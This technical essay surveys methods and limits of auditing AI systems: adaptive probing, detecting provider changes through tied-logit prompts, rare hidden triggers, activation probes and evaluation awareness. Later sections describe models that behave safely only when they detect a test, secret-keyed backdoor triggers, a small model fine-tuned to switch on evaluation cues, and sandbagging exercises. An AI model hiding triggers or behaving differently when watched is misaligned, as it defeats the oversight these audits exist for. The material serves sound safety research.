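The theorem is about exponents, so it leaves room for an advantage in short audits. Harrow, Hassidim and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive versus non-adaptive strategies for quantum channel discrimination*, give several examples with ordinary, non-quantum channels. In one of them, the tester may ask two questions, and the two candidates are equally likely beforehand. As an audit, it looks like this, with three possible answers *a*, *b* and *c*:

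| Prompt | Reference policy (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Changed policy (*a*, *b*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86, 0.14, 0 | 0.15, 0.85, 0 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

An auditor who must choose both prompts in advance does best with prompts 2 and 3 and identifies the right policy 90% of the time. An adaptive auditor starts with prompt 1, the best prompt for a single question. If the answer is *a*, the reference policy looks more likely, and the auditor asks prompt 3. If the changed policy is actually running, it answers *b* half the time, and that answer identifies it. If the first answer is *b*, the auditor asks prompt 4. If the reference policy is actually running, it answers *a* half the time, which identifies it. The follow-up question therefore corrects half of the wrong first guesses and raises the success rate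 to 92.75%.

This advantage is smaller than the gain from one extra question. Without adapting, an auditor who asks prompt 4 three times, and concludes that the changed policy is running if and only if *a* never appears, is right 93.75% of the time.

Harrow and colleagues prove that if no single question distinguishes two classical channels perfectly, then no finite number of questions does, even when the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. Quantum channels can behave differently. The paper's main example is a pair that a tester can distinguish perfectly with two adaptive uses, but not with any finite number of uses whose inputs are fixed in advance.

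### When several policies are possible on each side

Adaptive probing has a more lasting advantage when the auditor doesn't know exactly which two policies to compare. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (Bergh, Datta and Salzmann, 2023) studies hypotheses that each cover a set of channels, and gives an example where adapting doubles the error exponent.

In audit terms, suppose that a provider runs a system in either an American or a British setup, and that the spelling of every answer reveals which. The auditor has two prompts and checks whether a certain phrase appears in the answer. It appears with these frequencies:

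| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, either setup | 50% | 50% |
| Changed, American setup | 75% | 50% |
| Changed, British setup | 50% | 75% |

In the American setup, only prompt 1 reveals the change, with a divergence of 0.144 nats per answer, and in the British setup only prompt 2 does. An auditor who fixes the prompts in advance has to allow for both setups and does best by alternating the prompts. Half the questions then reveal nothing, so the average divergence is 0.072 nats per answer. An adaptive auditor identifies the setup from the spelling of the first answer and then uses only the prompt that reveals the change. By Stein's estimate, reducing the miss probability to 1% takes about 64 questions with the fixed plan and about 32 with the adaptive one.

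The difference in spelling is essential because the transcript formula averages over audits of the reference policy, so an unchanged system's answers must already indicate which prompt would reveal a change. If both setups used the same spelling, an unchanged system's answers would not indicate which prompt to prefer. Any strategy would then ask at least one of the two prompts no more than half the time on average, and the exponent for a change that affects only that prompt would again be 0.072. Following up suspicious answers would still help the auditor confirm a change, which would make false accusations rarer.

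The advantage also disappears if the provider may send each request to either setup at random, because the spelling of one answer then doesn't predict the setup behind the next. More generally, Bergh and colleagues prove that for classical channels, a plan fixed in advance achieves the same exponent as the best adaptive one if both sets of channels are convex, meaning that each set contains every random mixture of its members.

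Each pair of one legitimate and one improper policy has a divergence at the prompt that best separates them, and the adaptive exponent can't exceed the smallest of these divergences. This limit isn't always achievable. Auditors will probably often fall short of it when answers only hint at the setup, because they then have to use some questions to find out which case applies.

#### Why auditors usually face sets of policies

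In practice, auditors can rarely specify even one of the two policies exactly. Honest providers vary their settings and hardware, so "no improper change" covers many policies. Improper changes also take many forms, and each may show up most clearly at a different prompt. An auditor can use the first answers to narrow down the possibilities, then choose later prompts that best distinguish those that remain. How much this helps depends partly on whether the provider's servers spread requests over several configurations at random, which brings the situation closer to the convex case.

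Auditors who want to measure performance also have to learn which prompts to concentrate on. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, consider a system that samples several answers to each question and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. The auditor wants to know how accuracy depends on the number of samples, but doesn't know beforehand which questions give noisier results. For each benchmark, Sarkar and Baichoo prove a minimum amount of data that every valid audit needs. They also describe an audit that learns how to divide its samples among the questions. When the required precision is high, this lets it come within a logarithmic factor of one of the main components of that minimum.

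They also built a simpler audit that asks every question equally often but measures the noise as it goes. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it needed 79,133 answers to estimate accuracy to within about three percentage points for every number of samples up to 64. A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000.

### Systems that remember

All of these results assume that the system treats each question independently of earlier ones. Many deployed assistants can store information about a user and use it in later conversations, which breaks this assumption.

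Suppose the changed system and the reference system both answer the first prompt with a random six-digit number. If the next prompt quotes that number, the changed system gives an agreed phrase 99% of the time and the reference system gives it 1% of the time. The two systems behave identically on every other prompt. If the auditor opens a new account for each prompt, the observed divergence is always zero, because the account has no earlier number to quote. An auditor who stays in one account and copies the number from the first answer into the second prompt gets 4.5 nats of divergence from two prompts. With a fixed list of prompts, the auditor would have to guess the number and would get about 4.5 millionths of a nat.

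The data processing inequality also holds when the system remembers earlier prompts. The auditor's choices still cancel, but each term in the sum now depends on the earlier transcript as well as on the prompt. The limit of *n* times the largest divergence at any single prompt no longer holds if the auditor measured those divergences in new accounts. Hayashi's theorem also fails, and the advantage of adapting can be very large. Harrow and colleagues mention an earlier result about a pair of quantum channels with memory that a tester can distinguish optimally only by adapting.

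An auditor can restore the assumption by opening a new account for every question, if the system stores its memories by account. The audit then covers only how the system treats new users. To find changes that depend on a user's history, the auditor has to treat a sequence of conversations as one prompt, and there are far more possible sequences than single prompts.

### Prompts with two tied answers

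For a system without memory, the best an auditor can do is find a prompt with a large $D(x)$, but calculating $D(x)$ requires knowing both policies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find very revealing prompts without knowing either. The method needs only the first token of each answer, so it works on endpoints that don't return log-probabilities.

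At temperature zero, a model always chooses the token with the highest logit. For most prompts, one token's logit is well above the rest, so a small change to the model doesn't change the output. For a few prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call *Border Inputs*, two tokens tie for the highest logit. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and an output that used to vary between the two tokens becomes constant.

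They measure the sensitivity of a prompt with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let *h* be the direction in which the model's weights change, and let $J_z$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so that $J_z h$ lists how fast each logit changes. If *p* is the vector of token probabilities at temperature *T*, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

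The part after $1/T^2$ is the variance of the logit change over tokens drawn from *p*. It is zero if all the logits move by the same amount, since this leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a small weight change of size ε, the KL divergence between the first-token distributions before and after the change is about $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$.

As the temperature approaches zero, there are two possible limits:

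- If a single token has the highest logit, the ratio goes to zero. The probability of any other token shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the variance vanishes.
- If two or more tokens share the highest logit, the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction of change. The tied tokens keep equal probabilities, so the variance stays positive while $1/T^2$ grows without limit.

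The effect is already strong at low nonzero temperatures. Suppose only two tokens matter and an update changes the gap between their logits by 0.01. The table gives the divergence per sampled token, in nats.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | One token ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.120 | about $10^{-87}$ |
| 0.001 | 4.31 | effectively 0 |

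At temperature 1, neither prompt is much help in detecting the update. At temperature 0.001, an auditor can detect it from one or two answers to the tied prompt, but would never detect it from answers to the other prompt.

#### Why the growing signal respects the inequality

The temperature determines how much of a difference in the logits reaches the sampled token, so lowering it can reveal a difference that already existed. If we treat the logits as the response, the softmax and the random draw are the interface, and by the data processing inequality the token's divergence can't exceed that of the logits. An auditor can't reproduce the effect of a lower temperature by processing tokens sampled at temperature 1. They have to send new requests at the lower temperature, which changes the interface.

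Without noise, the logits of two different models would have an infinite divergence, and the limit would be trivial. Real servers add a little noise, so the divergence is finite. Suppose the gap between the top two logits varies from request to request with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an update shifts its average from 0 to 0.02. The divergence between the gap's distributions before and after the update is 2 nats. At temperature zero, the auditor sees only which token is ahead. The first token leads 50% of the time before the update and 97.7% of the time afterwards, a divergence of 1.21 nats. This prompt, a Border Input, therefore preserves about 60% of the difference. At a prompt where the average gap is 2, the same update also produces a divergence of 2 nats in the logits, but the auditor sees almost none of it because the leading token practically never changes.

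Other request settings can also expose the logits. Logit bias adds a chosen amount to a token's logit, so an auditor could use it at almost any prompt to create a tie between the two most likely tokens by raising the second one's logit. Researchers used logit bias in 2024 to recover withheld log-probabilities, before several large providers removed or restricted it.

#### Finding the ties

Chauvin and colleagues find many ties between logits, which would practically never occur if logits were exact real numbers. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and the noise in served models. To find them, the auditor sends very short prompts at temperature zero, up to three times each, and keeps the prompts that produce more than one first token.

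Trying each prompt up to three times takes slightly fewer requests than stopping at two. If a fraction *f* of prompts are Border Inputs with evenly tied tokens, finding one takes 4/*f* requests on average with up to two attempts per prompt, and 4/*f* − 2/3 with up to three. Allowing a fourth attempt lowers the average only if more than three-quarters of prompts are Border Inputs. In tests on nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 Border Inputs per model, or roughly 0.5% to 6%.

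The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record the system's normal behaviour. To check for a change later, they send five of these prompts three times each and compare the tokens with the record. Fifteen tokens are enough because the expected change is so large. If the ties are even and the draws independent, an unchanged system returns the same token all three times at a given prompt with probability 1/4, and it does this at all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. A system in which every tie has broken does it in every check.

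The adaptive search takes place before any change to the system, so it adds nothing to the transcript divergence. It still helps because the unchanged system's answers show which prompts are sensitive, as the spelling did in the example with two setups.

#### Results on open models and commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tested Border Inputs on the same kinds of small changes as in their earlier work on log-probabilities. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $2.20 and give an AUC of 0.9. The best other text-only method, Gao and colleagues' test run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Even when the change was a single training step on one example, Border Inputs had an AUC of 0.87. This is close to the log-probability test's performance, although the auditor sees only one token per request.

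They also searched for Border Inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one Border Input on 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts raised the share to 76%, and including models that have to produce some reasoning first raised it to 78%. Two endpoints hid the reasoning trace, so the first token was unavailable. The sample excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models.

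A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search cost less than half a cent. One of the eight matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, involving a DeepSeek model, may be related to a similar redirection. The other five have no public explanation.

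A broken tie is good evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what, because a method this sensitive may also react to new hardware or software. The auditor also needs an earlier record from the same endpoint. A Border Input at one provider was more likely than other prompts to be one at another provider of the same model (odds ratio 2.4), but many didn't carry over, so an auditor can't find ties on a trusted copy of the model and expect an honest provider to reproduce them. If the provider had already substituted a cheaper model before the first check, the record would describe the substitute, and later checks would detect no change.

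## Behaviour that the audit's prompts rarely trigger

So far, audits have missed differences mainly because the interface discarded them, as the safe/harmful label discards the marker. An audit can also miss a difference because none of its prompts brings it out. If two policies respond identically to every prompt the auditor sends, even an interface that returns full text and log-probabilities can't distinguish them.

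Because the policy divergence is an average over prompts, it can be tiny in an audit and large in real use. Suppose two policies differ only on one kind of prompt, called a *trigger*. On a trigger, the reference policy gives a safe answer 99% of the time and the changed policy does so 1% of the time, so the divergence on a trigger is 4.5 nats. If one audit prompt in 100,000 is a trigger, the policy divergence is 0.000045 nats, and 10,000 prompts provide a total of 0.45 nats. If a fifth of the prompts in real use are triggers, the policy divergence is 0.9 nats, and five conversations provide a total of 4.5 nats.

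Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Applied to the audit figure, Pinsker's inequality shows that the policies' rates of harmful answers to audit prompts differ by less than half a percentage point. In real use, the rates differ by almost 20 points.

### The error of an audit with random prompts

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this gap into a lower bound on an auditor's error. Each response has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and the auditor wants to estimate the average loss in deployment, called the deployment risk. The bound uses four quantities:

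- ε is the largest share of audit prompts that can be triggers.
- δ is the smallest share of deployment prompts that can be triggers.
- *L* is the difference in average loss between triggers and other prompts under the unsafe policy.
- *m* is the number of prompts the auditor draws at random from the audit distribution.

The proof uses the two-point method, which considers two possibilities that the auditor can't easily tell apart. Here they are a safe policy and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. Their deployment risks differ by at least δ*L*. The probability that none of the *m* prompts is a trigger is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and in that case both policies produce the same record. The total variation distance between the distributions of the two records is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

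Now suppose that the two policies are equally likely. Any estimate of the risk amounts to a guess about which policy is running, depending on which side of the midpoint between the two risks it falls. A wrong guess means an error of at least δ*L*/2. The smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is one minus the total variation, so the guess is wrong with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m/2$. Multiplying the two gives

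$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

This is an average over the two policies, so the expected error is at least this large for one of them.

The table takes ε = 1 in 100,000, δ = 0.2 and *L* = 1.

| Random audit prompts | Chance of meeting a trigger | Lower bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.018 |
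| 300,000 | 95% | 0.002 |

The bound can be doubled, and so can every figure in the last column. When a record fits both policies, the estimate's distances from the two risks add up to at least δ*L*, so they average at least δ*L*/2. After 10,000 prompts without a trigger, an auditor who reports no extra risk is off by 0.2 if the policy is unsafe, and one who reports an extra risk of 0.1 is off by 0.1 whether the policy is safe or unsafe.

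The gap between ε and δ can be large without any concealment by the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with little snow and a customer then drives only in a snowy region. Another example is a chatbot that is tested with few abusive prompts but receives many from its users.

### When the auditor chooses the prompts

The passive bound assumes random prompts. An auditor who chooses prompts adaptively might hit triggers far more often than ε, so Srivastava proves a separate bound for this case. The construction scatters the triggers at random. A hash function, which assigns each prompt a random-looking number, makes every prompt a trigger with probability ε, and the answers to earlier prompts give no clue about the next one. Whatever the strategy, *m* questions then hit a trigger with probability at most *m*ε, and the midpoint argument gives

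$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and *m* = 10,000, this bound is about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is so weak because it no longer depends on δ. If every prompt has the same probability ε of being a trigger, then any fixed distribution of prompts, including the deployment distribution, contains a share ε of triggers on average. Srivastava proves this in a lemma and concludes that the random construction can't make triggers both rare for the auditor and common in deployment. The unsafe policy's extra risk is only ε*L* on average, so an auditor who sent no prompts and reported no extra risk would be off by an average of 0.00001.

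Srivastava recovers the large gap by making a cryptographic assumption. Each prompt contains two strings and is a trigger if a certain function turns the second string into the first. Anyone with a secret key can find a matching second string for any first string, so every deployment prompt can be a trigger. An auditor who lacks the key and can't compute the function has practically no chance of finding a match.

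The gap depends more on the secret than on the cryptography, because a long random password that appears in deployment prompts but is unknown to the auditor would create the same gap without any unproven assumption. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the deployment prompts don't depend on where the triggers are. A malicious provider could arrange such a password, but snow and abusive language aren't secrets, and an auditor can think of them by asking who will use the system.

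### What knowledge of likely triggers is worth

Even a vague suspicion about what triggers a behaviour can greatly reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor suspects abusive prompts, and 1% of the abusive prompts they write are in fact triggers. If half their prompts are abusive and the other half are random, they have a 95% chance of finding a trigger within about 600 prompts, compared with 300,000 if all the prompts are random. If the suspicion is wrong, the random half can still find a trigger, but the auditor needs 600,000 prompts for the same chance.

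An auditor who can draw prompts from deployment itself does better still. With δ = 0.2, 14 prompts give a 95% chance that at least one is a trigger. OpenAI has tried a version of this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

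In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts did so in 7. However, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their test environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the slightly outdated prompts added relatively little error.

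Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They used about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least once a misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. Of the predicted rates, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tool use and longer tasks, which WildChat hardly contains, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

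Even an audit with realistic prompts can be too small to reveal rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures before anyone has seen one. They record the probability *p* that each audit prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which is much more informative than whether a single answer was harmful, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

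An audit's highest scores can help predict rarer behaviour only if audit and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and the risk builds up gradually from one prompt to the next. Srivastava's unsafe policy violates the assumption of gradual risk because it matches the safe policy exactly on every prompt that isn't a trigger. The highest scores in an audit without triggers therefore provide no evidence of its unsafe behaviour.

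Real models seem to lie between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. An auditor who samples one answer per request would miss most of this risk even with the right prompts.

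A prompt's wording can also affect whether the model gives a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A test set with one prompt per topic can therefore cover every topic and still miss wordings that are far more likely to produce harmful answers.

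### Assuming that the system pursues a goal

An auditor might also try to predict behaviour in untested situations from the system's apparent goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out the limits of such predictions. It assumes that the system chooses whatever maximises its expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where the auditor observed it.

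In one example, a medical AI chooses treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. A hospital then wants to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models can fit everything the auditor has seen but lead to different treatment choices for the new patients. This is possible because an unobserved factor, such as fitness, may affect both blood pressure and recovery.

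In the simplest case, let *s* be the share of observed patients who already had that blood pressure, whichever treatment they received, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the average utilities of two treatments for those patients, between 0 and 1. The system might believe that the remaining patients would do arbitrarily well or badly at the new blood pressure. The auditor can therefore be sure that it won't choose treatment *b* over treatment *a* only if

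$$s\,u_a \;>\; s\,u_b + (1-s).$$

With average utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this requires *s* to be above 59%. Even with utilities of 1 and 0, *s* has to be above 50%. So assuming that the system is competent doesn't make up for a lack of coverage, and a situation that appears once in 100,000 observations is useless for this kind of prediction.

Bellot and colleagues show that the auditor can rule out more decisions by observing the system in several environments, or by assuming that certain hidden causes are absent. But if the auditor knows only that some part of the environment will change in an unspecified way, it can't rule out any decision. Srivastava assumes even less about the system, so an audit without triggers can't rule out any of the extra risk δ*L*.

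### Probes of the model's internals

Srivastava suggests that auditors can get around the limits on black-box audits with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe reports whether a prompt has put the model into its trigger state. Its specificity α₀ is the probability that it correctly stays silent, its sensitivity α₁ is the probability that it catches a trigger, and its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava states that it is enough to collect

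$$m\;\ge\;\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the audit distribution. With γ = 0.8 and $\varepsilon_R$ = η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each. The trigger probability ε doesn't appear in the formula, so the problem of rare triggers seems to have gone away.

An auditor who has a sample of deployment prompts doesn't have to rely on audit prompts that rarely trigger the behaviour. The auditor can send the deployment prompts to the model and grade the answers, without needing a probe. If each loss is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average loss on about 740 independently sampled prompts is within 0.05 of the true risk with at least 95% probability.

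The proof also contains an error. To estimate the loss on triggers, Srivastava combines the average loss of the responses that the probe flags with the average loss of the rest, but the formula leaves out the sizes of the two groups. Suppose that 20% of deployment prompts are triggers, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other prompts. Even with unlimited deployment samples, the formula gives a risk of 0.11 instead of 0.20. Including the group sizes corrects the estimate, but the probe then cancels out, leaving the plain average loss.

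A probe is more useful for estimating how common triggers are in traffic that is too large to grade. The auditor can correct for its errors as for a grader's. If the probe flags a share *q* of prompts, the estimated share of triggers is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

The correction fails if the auditor has the error rates wrong. Suppose an auditor believes that a probe with a sensitivity of 90% flags 1% of harmless prompts, when it flags 5%. The auditor will report that 4.5% of prompts are triggers when there are none, and collecting more samples won't fix the error.

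Error rates measured on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. After accounting for false alarms on ordinary traffic, γ was about 0.85 for short attacks and 0.004 for long ones. Since the required number of samples grows as 1/γ², long attacks would require roughly 50,000 times as many. A better design, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of long attacks but 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

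An auditor looking for rare behaviour will also have few examples for training or testing a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples generally improved the probes. They could measure this because they had a large labelled test set, which an auditor of a new danger would lack. If the auditor has only three triggers for testing and the probe catches all three, its sensitivity could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind exercise with models that hid some of their abilities, and found probes more effective than black-box methods but hard to calibrate and validate.

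A model's activations may reveal more than its text, although the data processing inequality means that a probe's readings can't distinguish two models better than the activations it reads. A model that checks every prompt for a password might show traces of that check even when the password is absent, and a suitable probe could detect them. If the check leaves no traces on ordinary prompts, the auditor still has to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

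Access to the weights helps more directly when the prompt is known and the harmful response is rare. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. To make the estimate correct for the original model, they multiply each harmful answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the original model to that under the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Each estimate covers only one prompt, so the auditor still has to choose which prompts to examine.

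## Models that can tell a test from real use

The absence of any sign of a test is a trigger that most audits, by their nature, leave out. Test prompts often look like exam questions or staged dilemmas, and many language models now recognise this. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested.

Suppose the changed policy copies the reference policy whenever a prompt looks like a test and gives mostly harmful answers otherwise. If every prompt in the audit looks like a test, the auditor gets no evidence of the change. The data processing inequality still holds for the audit, but the audit doesn't measure how the system behaves in use, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

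A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without intending to deceive anyone. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes a model that relies on features common in tests and fails without them from one that uses those features to decide when to pursue a different objective. The two can look identical during a test, and the paper's formal argument covers both.

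### Why a clean test record fits more than one policy

Santos-Grueiro asks whether good behaviour in tests can show that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended rules in every situation. The argument that it can't has three premises:

1. Testing is finite, so the auditor sees only a limited set of interactions.
2. The model receives a cue that correlates with testing, and some of the policies it might have can use that cue. The cue might be a phrase in the system prompt, the format of a question or a restricted set of tools.
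3. Two of these policies agree in every interaction that the tests can produce, whatever cue comes with it, and differ elsewhere.

The probability of a test record is a product of the probabilities of the auditor's prompts and the model's responses, averaged over the cues. By the third premise, every factor is the same under both policies, so every possible record is equally likely under both. Therefore, no rule for reaching a verdict can do better than guessing.

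The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise. Even without a cue, two policies could agree on every tested prompt and differ on the rest, as with rare triggers. The cue explains why more testing may not help. If every new test carries it, the auditor can add thousands of prompts without reaching the situations where the policies differ.

The theorem applies only if every test prompt contains the cue. Suppose 1% of the test prompts lack it, and the changed policy answers 99% of those harmfully while the reference policy never gives a harmful answer. An auditor then has a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer within about 300 prompts. Santos-Grueiro's definition of evaluation awareness includes any correlation between cue and test, however weak, but a weak correlation doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

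### A small model trained to switch

To show that such policies exist in real language models, Santos-Grueiro built one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public AI safety dataset. Santos-Grueiro combined each prompt with two system prompts, one indicating an evaluation and the other deployment, and deliberately gave the model more evaluation examples. The model learned to output the label REFUSE for an evaluation and COMPLY for deployment, so it never had to write a harmful answer. Training took 300 to 600 steps on one ordinary graphics processor.

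The model chose the right label for every new prompt under the same two system prompts. An auditor who used only the evaluation wording would have seen the model refuse every time.

The switch broke down when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning:

| Reworded system prompt | REFUSE | COMPLY | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicates an evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
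| Indicates deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model chose the intended label in 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% and calls the difference, 0.84, a "policy risk gap". The name is misleading because most of the gap comes from responses with no valid label. When the model did give a label, it was almost always REFUSE, even in deployment, possibly because the training data contained more evaluation examples.

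So the model had learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to the idea of being tested. An auditor who knew the deployment wording could have exposed the switch with one prompt. The experiment shows that standard fine-tuning can produce a policy that passes every test of a certain kind and behaves differently elsewhere. It provides no evidence about how often such policies arise when nobody trains for them, or whether the leading models have them.

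### How much a weak cue allows

The data processing inequality can also help the auditor here. A model can respond to the *regime* (test or deployment) only through what it observes. If its observations are nearly the same in both regimes, its behaviour must be too.

Let *R* be the regime, with test and deployment equally likely, let *Z* be everything the model observes, and let *A* be its response. The version of the inequality for mutual information gives

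$$I(A;R)\le I(Z;R).$$

The right-hand side is the *leak*, the information about the regime in the model's observations. To turn it into a limit on behaviour, let $P_T$ and $P_D$ be the distributions of responses in tests and in deployment, and let *M* be their average. Because the regimes are equally likely,

$$I(A;R)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_D\,\|\,M).$$

Since *M* lies halfway between the two, its total variation from each is half the total variation between them. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is therefore at least 2(TV/2)², or TV²/2. The same is true of their average, so

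$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T,P_D)\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If 0.02 nats leak, the probability of any kind of response can differ by at most 0.2 between tests and deployment. At 0.5 nats or more, the formula allows a difference of 1, so it rules nothing out.

The formula is slightly loose. Someone who sees a single response and guesses the regime is wrong with probability at least (1 − TV)/2, and Fano's inequality turns this into a sharper limit:

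$$\ln 2-h\!\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}\right)\le I(Z;R),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Leak (nats) | Largest gap, from √(2I) | Largest gap, sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.693 | 1 | 1 |

In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but are present only half the time in deployment. One version of the agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

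If the guardrails are the only cue, and are either fully present or absent, they leak 0.216 nats. The formula then allows a gap of 0.66, and the second agent's actual gap was 0.48. The total variation between the cue's distributions in tests and in real use is 0.50, which is a tighter limit. Total variation can't increase through an interface either, so an auditor who can measure it directly doesn't need mutual information.

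The formula relies on both regimes being equally likely. If only one interaction in 1,000 were a test, even a perfect cue would provide only 0.008 nats of information about the regime. The formula would give a maximum gap of 0.13, even though the model could behave completely differently in tests. An auditor therefore has to calculate the leak as if half the interactions were tests.

Weak cues can also add up during a long task. If a hundred cues are independent within each regime and each leaks 0.005 nats, together they can leak up to 0.5 nats.

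### From behaviour to risk

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, applies the same argument to risk. If every action has a loss between 0 and *B*, the average loss in tests and the average loss in deployment satisfy

$$|\text{risk in tests}-\text{risk in deployment}|\le B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

For a harm rate, *B* is 1. If 1% of test responses are harmful and the leak is 0.02 nats, the harm rate in deployment is at most 21%. Using the 1% figure in the calculation lowers that limit to about 9%.

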